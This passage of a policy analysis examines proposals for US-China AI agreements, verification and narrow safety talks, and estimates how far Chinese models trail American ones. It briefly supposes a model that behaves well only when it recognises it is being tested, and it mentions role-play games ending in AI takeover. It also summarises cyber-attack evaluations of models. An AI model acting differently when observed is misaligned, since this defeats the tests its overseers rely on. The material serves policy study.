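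But the governments could not take back the published research. If the agreement collapsed, China would keep everything it had learned from American companies, and the United States would no longer have what it had traded that knowledge for. Kokotajlo himself says that you can't really uninvent algorithms, although he is making a different point. American negotiators would have good reason to ask for publication in stages, with the most valuable methods last.

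The threat of destruction may also not be believable. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, she raised Tom Davidson's objection that a government that destroys its rival's chips will lose its own, at a time when its economy depends on them. China might therefore cheat and bet that Washington would do nothing. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be enormous and says it should be, so that nobody destroys chips over a tariff. He also accepts that a future American president might race ahead, betting that other countries would not carry out the threat. He thinks they would let this happen only if they believed the danger was fairly small, but they could be wrong, and bad judgment by regulators is his greatest worry about the whole plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, goes further and argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres invite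 a first strike, since each side might fear losing them in a false alarm.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If the slowdown collapsed, the change would then be less sudden, because data centres take a long time to build. The ban would also stop the American advantage in chips from growing during the slowdown, which ought to appeal to Beijing. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant, but he prefers his own because he thinks new methods are riskier than more chips, and because a large supply of chips would let companies use safer but less efficient designs.

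MIRI's exit terms are simpler and less realistic. The agreement would have no end date, though the coalition might lift the limits after alignment researchers had years of success and governments had dealt with problems such as misuse and unemployment. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large chip clusters or send them abroad, and the others could still attack its data centres if it then tried to build superintelligence. This could work against a small country, but nobody could force the United States or China, the two most likely to leave, to give up their chips.

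The AI Futures Project has tested Plan A in about ten role-playing games, which went better on average than games that began without a deal. But in roughly two of them, a new American administration dropped the limits after several years, companies rushed ahead, and AI took over. In the one Kokotajlo describes in most detail, the players had capped compute without opening up the research, so they had learned little about alignment by the time the limits ended. About ten games run by the group that wrote the plan are weak evidence, but an election could very plausibly end an agreement like this.

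### Cheating and inspection

Many Americans would expect China to sign, let the United States slow down, and carry on in secret. Plan A describes how China might run a covert project under a hydroelectric power station with smuggled chips. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid all the rest, the declared projects would still have about 66 times as much compute as the hidden one, and Alexander reports an estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The scenario gives the hidden project less than a 10 per cent chance of winning.

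Kokotajlo also argues that if a hidden cluster with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have. So anyone who thinks cheating would be that easy should fear a race without a deal even more. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make one enforceable.

The open research weakens his case, because a covert project could use it too. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a project with one sixty-sixth of the compute could, after about four years, train what the declared sites could train at the start. Plan A aims to slow that improvement, and the declared projects would also advance during that time, but deliberately slowly.

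A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a sharper objection, that China would gain simply by slowing the United States, even if its secret project didn't win. But China's own declared companies would have to slow down too. A partial answer in Kokotajlo's interview is that the declared projects could speed up if they suspected a rival was gaining on them. Still, China would receive the American methods whether it cheated or not, so Beijing might think it had little to lose by running a small covert project as a hedge. The penalty for getting caught would have to be large, and the main penalty in Plan A is the mutual destruction that governments might not dare to use.

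MIRI relies more on surprise inspections. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their satellites and spies, but this veto is a serious gap in a treaty between governments that don't trust each other.

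Other critics worry that the checks would give governments too much power. Another reader of the blog wrote that constant monitoring of all compute by the American and Chinese governments was at least as frightening as superintelligence. Kokotajlo responds to this sort of criticism by saying that customers' conversations would stay private and that each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them. MIRI concedes that governments could abuse its rules, but argues that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a much greater threat to freedom.

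Chinese companies might object even more strongly, since some Chinese experts already see access to code and training data as a red line. Plan A would at least require the same openness from American companies, which have more to reveal. Kokotajlo thinks full openness is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors would settle for ordinary auditors, but he worries that a company could do a lot in the month between visits.

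## The case for narrow cooperation whoever leads

McGuire would wait until China gave up hope of catching up, and Plan A needs an American president willing to publish his country's methods. A third group of analysts, mostly at Washington think tanks, thinks the two governments can do useful work now without settling who leads. Each has its own reasons to fear an AI-designed pathogen or an escaped agent, whichever country is ahead. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), thinks a formal agreement may be "near impossible" but also unnecessary. Sacks thinks Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries to give their officials room to work.

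### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the fullest version of this case in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026). Under the approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country tests its own models and regulates its own companies for its own protection, whatever the other does. Talks help experts on both sides get better at this work, which makes an accident that crosses borders less likely. They also give each government some idea of the other's precautions. Without that, Sheehan expects both countries' leaders to assume that their rival has abandoned safety in order to win.

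Suppose Chinese testers find that a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They describe the warning signs to American officials, who pass them on to an American company. The company finds the same problem in its own model and delays the release. The conversation has made a model safer, even though Washington promised nothing and Beijing could not have demanded the delay. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested this kind of test as a topic for talks between the two countries, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He also suggested sandboxes, which are closed environments for trying out agents. He thinks Americans could learn from China too, since its regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models.

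Sheehan would not offer China chips in exchange for safety work. He argues that safety work never ends and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only chips from the talks, he would walk away.

David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, says of any Chinese commitment that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That is a serious objection to a pause, but it hardly applies to safety in parallel, where neither country makes a promise that the other has to check. However, neither gets much assurance either. As a substitute, Sheehan suggests long technical conversations, which he says show whether the people on the other side have thought hard about a risk. That is useful, but it doesn't predict what their government will do, since many people at American AI companies understand the dangers very well and the companies are racing anyway.

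Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably realize this and may say less as a result.

The approach also requires Beijing to have its own reasons for caution, and some evidence suggests it does. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), an American official said the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. One unnamed official's account is weak evidence, but a party that fears losing power would not need an American concession to act.

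### What Brookings writers would discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular expert meetings based on Sheehan's framework. Their plan would leave out Chinese access to models such as Mythos, which is politically impossible in Washington. They also want both governments to send technical experts and officials senior enough to speak for their government. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's highest leaders, who would bring authority but could turn a technical exchange into a political one.

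Kyle Chan goes a little further, proposing in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that the two countries write common, non-binding safety guidelines for releasing frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to aim for even shared norms. Guidelines would give officials something to point to when a company released a model without safeguards, but the two governments might then spend their meetings arguing over the text. Chan is more cautious about sharing information. At the October event he suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

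James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, took a similar view at the same event. He said arms control was not a suitable model because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

### Why 2026 might go better than 2024

Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) on the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. He thinks the Geneva talks failed because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things, and that they could now agree on what to discuss. Mythos and other American models have made the danger concrete, and Chinese models will probably soon have similar abilities. Chinese researchers have also started to test for extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Lab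 designed its own evaluations, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

Singer's argument implies that the size of the gap matters, even if it doesn't matter who leads. A country whose models are too weak to help anyone build a weapon has little to test or contribute. Narrow cooperation may therefore work better when the follower is close behind, whereas McGuire expects the opposite for a larger deal.

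Shared concern is older than Singer suggests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents collected in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The talks still failed, so overlap in documents matters less than whether both governments send people who are ready to discuss it. Trump has also since rescinded one of the main American documents, an executive order of Biden's.

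In September, Beijing agreed to an incident channel without a public concession on chips. This supports Singer's view a little, though officials may not yet have had the technical conversation he wanted.

### Kimmel's poll of negotiators and safety experts

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for US-China government talks on AI, and published the results in ChinaTalk in September. Seven participants were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in Track II talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

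Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

Four topics had the best combined scores for feasibility and value:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI could enable
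- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk, which the two countries have discussed before

Only nuclear risk is on both lists. The people who have negotiated with Beijing gave the other three at most an even chance, so much of those three's high combined scores must come from their value or from the Track II group's optimism.

The former officials have reasons for their pessimism. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI hotline could fail in the same way.

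The poll is too small to rank topics that scored close together. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points, which could easily move a topic across the 50 per cent line. Kimmel also found his participants through professional contacts and, for the safety group, referrals. The negotiators were all American, so they were partly guessing what Beijing would accept. The gap between the two groups is more believable than the order of the topics because it appeared on nearly every topic.

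### Why the order of the race matters less here

These topics mostly concern harms to both countries. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus, it would spread in China and the United States whichever country's model had helped to design it. Chinese and American members of a Track II dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University explored joint work on this problem in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. If China took the lead next year, each government would still have as much reason to want the other's models to refuse to help such a group.

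The leader can even gain by making the follower safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States benefited from better Soviet safeguards. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) add in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

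Fixing open-source software has a similar advantage, because Chinese and American users can install the same repair and neither country has to lend the other its best model. But the country with the better model will probably find flaws first, and its intelligence agencies may prefer to keep them for their own use. That may be one reason this topic, which the former officials thought feasible, would still need the close cooperation Kimmel mentions.

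### Where the gap comes back

Sharing methods for testing AI models can also reveal ways to improve them. To learn whether a model could help make a weapon, testers have to draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a simple way to get better answers that developers have since built into some reasoning models. A good test for a dangerous ability can also give someone who wants that ability a way to measure progress toward it. The country with better tests, probably the United States for now, would give away more in an open exchange.

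Singer would not share the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Weighing safety against capability in this way is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages reliably before sharing the technique, and officials will argue over them.

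Bucknall and colleagues judge testing methods harder to share than safety protocols or research on verification. This complicates the narrow approach because Bessent wants to exchange testing practices, and Kimmel's best-scoring topics include biological and chemical weapons, where test details are especially sensitive. The two governments could still compare how they organise tests, when a result should delay a release, and what counts as an incident. That would be less useful than sharing the tests, but much safer for whoever is ahead.

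Rules on access would mainly burden China. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes one such rule in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. It would require developers of models above some level of hacking ability to check who their users are and monitor what they do. An American company that sells access to a closed model could add identity checks and keep selling, but a Chinese company that publishes its weights could not comply, because it has no control over who uses the model. Even a rule that every model must refuse to help with pathogens would have this effect, since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

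American companies would probably reach the threshold first, but the rule would affect them fairly little. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best models once they reached it. They could sell access instead, but they would then need chips to run the models, and export controls make those scarce. Beijing would also have reason to doubt Washington's motives. Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing research centre, points out that Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3, amid accusations of distillation.

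MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the US and China work together on making open-weight models secure, which is still an unsolved technical problem. They would not use the talks to press China on these models. This would keep the talks going but leave a large risk, since a terrorist could still download a powerful model.

The burden of a strict rule may come to fall more equally on the two countries. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to advanced models. If Beijing did this for its own security, it would be an example of safety in parallel, and no one could resent it as an American demand. Bessent wants American companies to release more open models to compete with China's, so a strict rule would increasingly hinder Washington too.

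### The risks it leaves out

Many people who worry about superintelligence think this agenda misses the main danger. Better tests and a hotline would not stop a company from building a system that nobody could control. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely point of no return is when AI systems start to improve themselves. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* asked Trump and Xi for a strong treaty to end the race.

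Narrow cooperation could also become an excuse for inaction. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want only to talk, because a dialogue makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules.

Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He does address loss of control, since he wants experts to discuss how to test for it. He also argues that even the best scientists don't know how to keep more powerful systems safe, so for now it matters more that both countries learn than that they follow identical rules. This is a good reply to someone who wants a common safety standard, but a weak one to someone who wants to stop AI development, because a pause doesn't require anyone to know how to make superintelligence safe.

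Reddy replies that a limit on development is unlikely anyway, because neither companies nor countries can risk slowing down alone. He is right about the incentives, but a treaty is meant to change them.

The better defence is that small steps could make larger ones possible. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact with the Soviets helped the United States share its nuclear locks, while a lack of contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Officials can build up from incident reports to something stronger if self-improving AI is a decade away, but probably not if it is only a year or two away, and McGuire's plan has the same problem.

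The dialogue could make better use of that time by including joint research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together, though each side would have to guard against back doors in the equipment. Neither country would have to promise to slow down, and both would have some of the verification tools ready if they later wanted a pause. None of the top four topics in Kimmel's poll covers this research.

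## How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best publicly available American models. The lag is probably eight or nine months if unreleased American models are included. Both estimates come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December. In July the lag looked so small that some people thought it had gone.

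Most proposals for a bargain depend on how far behind Chinese models are, because that affects how much of its lead the United States could safely give up.

### The newest scores

The Intelligence Index, a widely quoted scoreboard, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs it, released a new version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. By late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, while K3.1 Pro stood at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in a month.

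On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed by only three points. The gap grew in October because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because Chinese models got worse. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 per cent of the score, and long tasks that a model carries out by itself count for more. The later increase from 12 to 18 points is better evidence that American models pulled further ahead, because it came from a stronger American model rather than new tests.

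The overall score also hides large differences between the tests listed in ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, K3.1 Pro got 37 per cent and Opus 5.5 got 68. On a set of 70 scientific research tasks, K3.1 Pro got 34 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63. But K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests. On the other coding test, where software maintainers judge whether they would accept the model's changes, China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and narrowly beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

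Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights when these results came out, so the best models anyone could download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months if American companies manage to block distillation. The article also quotes a gap of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI as if it applied to general ability, but the figure seems to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured skill at hacking. Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

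### Kimi K3 and the July alarm

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that visitors to Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, preferred K3 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. K3 also cost 40 per cent less. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

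Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for paid work.

Kimi K3 did less well in government tests of its hacking ability. A week after K3's release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this with 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 achieved it with none.

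In a second test, the model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without help. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms.

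The testers switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure the most the models could do. A paying customer would get less help with hacking than the testers did.

### How Epoch and CAISI turn scores into months

Epoch AI has tracked the lag the longest. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released by then and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

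That analysis covers models up to December 2025, when the best American model scored 154 and the best Chinese one 145. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate the nine-point gap would take between seven and eight months to close if the American score stayed at 154.

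Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. Estimates therefore tend to make China look closer just after a big Chinese release and further behind just before one. ChinaTalk's estimate relies heavily on Epoch. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months based on "dozens of AI tests", which may well be Epoch's index, so these two figures should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

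CAISI runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method comes from the marking of school exams, with the models as students and the tasks as questions. Every model has an ability and every task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

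chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months, the figure McGuire uses.

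CAISI is not neutral. NIST, its parent agency, calls it a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two months later, it also reported a smaller lag in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

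### How 2.7 per cent can be eight months

A month before CAISI published its eight-month estimate for V4 Pro, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the two countries' best models had "closed almost completely". The top American model led its nearest Chinese rival by 2.7 per cent, according to the Stanford figure quoted in Business Today (2026). The article adds that DeepSeek's R1 had briefly drawn level in February 2025.

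The percentage appears to compare ratings from Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their comparisons with each other. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 per cent, one with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91 per cent.

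Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's main table in the week of 5 to 11 October with 1,525 points, and Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model with 1,488, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The 37-point lead means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer to K3's about 55 per cent of the time.

The 2.5 per cent figure has almost no meaning, because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point, as Celsius temperatures do. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but Gemini's lead would become 7.6 per cent.

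Even the win rate understates the gap in ability, because most people ask questions that any good model can answer, and they vote partly on style. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had 1,504 points in that October table. The much newer Opus 5.5 had 1,507, so most of a year's progress at Anthropic added only three points. Voters also rated Opus 4.6 clearly above K3, so on Arena's figures a small percentage gap was compatible with a lag of at least eight months.

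Other percentages in the news need the same care. In July, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, the top American model on the new Intelligence Index scored 26 per cent higher than the best Chinese model. These percentages are measured on different scales, so together they don't show a trend.

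Gaps in months are easier to compare, but they depend on how fast the leading models were improving. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January, and eight points behind on its index. At the old rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would have taken about seven months. American models must have been improving faster than before, so they gained those eight points in less time.

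### Easy tests, published tests and developers' own scores

When a test is too easy, strong and weak models both get nearly everything right, which can hide a large gap between them. Under CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds of success by about 14. The table shows what that means for tasks of three difficulties.

| Difficulty | V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 solves | Difference |
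|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | Under 3 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Very hard | 2% | 22% | 20 points |

The gap between the Chinese model V4 Pro and the American model GPT-5.5 varies by test. On a mathematics contest for American schools, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

The International Mathematical Olympiad has become too easy to measure the gap as well. In July the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100 per cent on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. The result shows that Chinese AI is excellent at this sort of mathematics. But a perfect score on the Olympiad's six problems doesn't show how much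 harder a problem the systems could have solved, so it can't show whether China is level with the United States in mathematics or some way behind.

Developers can also prepare for published tests, which makes the results less reliable. Test questions and answers end up in training data, sometimes by accident. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis from August, says that many companies buy training data for the tests where they are behind. It describes mild tuning of this kind as normal across the industry, so American companies do it too. Chinese developers may have a stronger motive, because a high ranking directly affects their share prices and ability to raise money.

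In CAISI's software engineering tests, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more on a private test than on a published one. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the published test and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, they scored 44 and 60. PortBench is also harder, so secrecy probably explains only part of the wider gap. Outsiders can't inspect a private test, so they have to trust that the government wrote a fair one.

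Developers report the tests that suit them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the tests in the company's own report, but CAISI found it level with an eight-month-old one, so the measured lag differed by six months depending on who chose the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

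### Differences between fields

The lag also varies with the kind of work. These are some of CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, alongside those of two American models. One is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale.

| Test | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 91 | 96 | 93 |
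| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to existing software | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | 21 | 41 | 57 |

The Chinese model is nearly level on short-answer questions but far behind on long tasks with many steps. ExploitBench is public, so private test questions can't fully explain the large gaps.

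UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar difference within hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. In the attack on the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute's summary gives a lag of four to seven months, which slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. Its V4 Pro did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the hacking frontier even when it was released.

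The institute is cautious about its results on these long attacks because it has few of them and can't always tell whether a stuck model lacks hacking knowledge or has lost track of a long plan. The reason hardly matters for guardrails, because the dangers that worry both governments, such as escaped agents and automated cyberattacks, mostly involve long tasks, where the American lead is larger than it is in the general figures.

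One estimate of the gap on long tasks is much smaller. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reported in September that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. It used data from METR, a research group that estimates the longest task a model can finish half the time, measured in hours of human work. The blogger scaling01 likes this measure in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because longer tasks are generally harder and hours of work have an obvious economic value.

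According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Neither rate is likely to hold that long, and the autumn scores moved in the other direction. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

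### Unreleased models and the cost of running them

Nearly all these comparisons use a model's public release date. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. But Chinese companies sometimes wait too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

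The true frontier matters more than the public one if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to do that research. A company choosing which model to buy only needs to consider the lag between public models.

Chinese models are cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at the network attack cost $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro could both always solve, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro 28 cents. A user could run V4 Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help when success is easy to check, as with code that can be tested, but much less when someone has to read every answer to find a good one.

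The best Chinese models have a smaller cost advantage. In July Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost 94 cents per task on its index, not much less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also depend on how much is spent on each task. Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on the new index between its lowest and highest settings, while its cost per task rises from 98 cents to just over $10. At the lowest setting it scores about 35, well under K3.1 Pro's 46. Headline scores usually come from models run on a generous budget, so someone with a dollar to spend on each task might rank the two countries differently.

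Even when a model's weights are published, not everyone can run it. K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. On the index as it stood in September, the best open model that fitted on a single server was ten points behind the leader, and the best that fitted on a single chip was 23 points behind. A criminal group without a data centre is therefore further from the frontier than Moonshot, although the group could rent the machines it needs.

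### Whether the lag is growing

| Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | 14 months |
| 2023 to 2025, average | Best Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026, average | Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | About 8 months |
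| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| June 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, long tasks (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | 4.4 months |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Best Chinese and US models (ChinaTalk) | 6 to 7 months, or 8 to 9 with unreleased models |

Some of these rows compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for comparing the two countries.

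The safest comparison is between estimates from the same tester. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between April and June, and UK AISI's also fell from 2025 to the middle of 2026. The gap on the Intelligence Index was six points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and three in August. So China was probably catching up in the first half of the year. Then the gap on the new index rose from 12 points in October to 18 in November, and the estimates in months gradually rose back to Epoch's old average.

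In the past three years, the lag fell early on from 14 months and has since gone up and down without shrinking steadily. It is probably growing now, but that rests on only a few months of data, and one strong release from Moonshot or DeepSeek could shorten it again. If American models are improving as fast as Epoch's figures for early 2026 imply, the capability gap will have widened even if the lag is unchanged.

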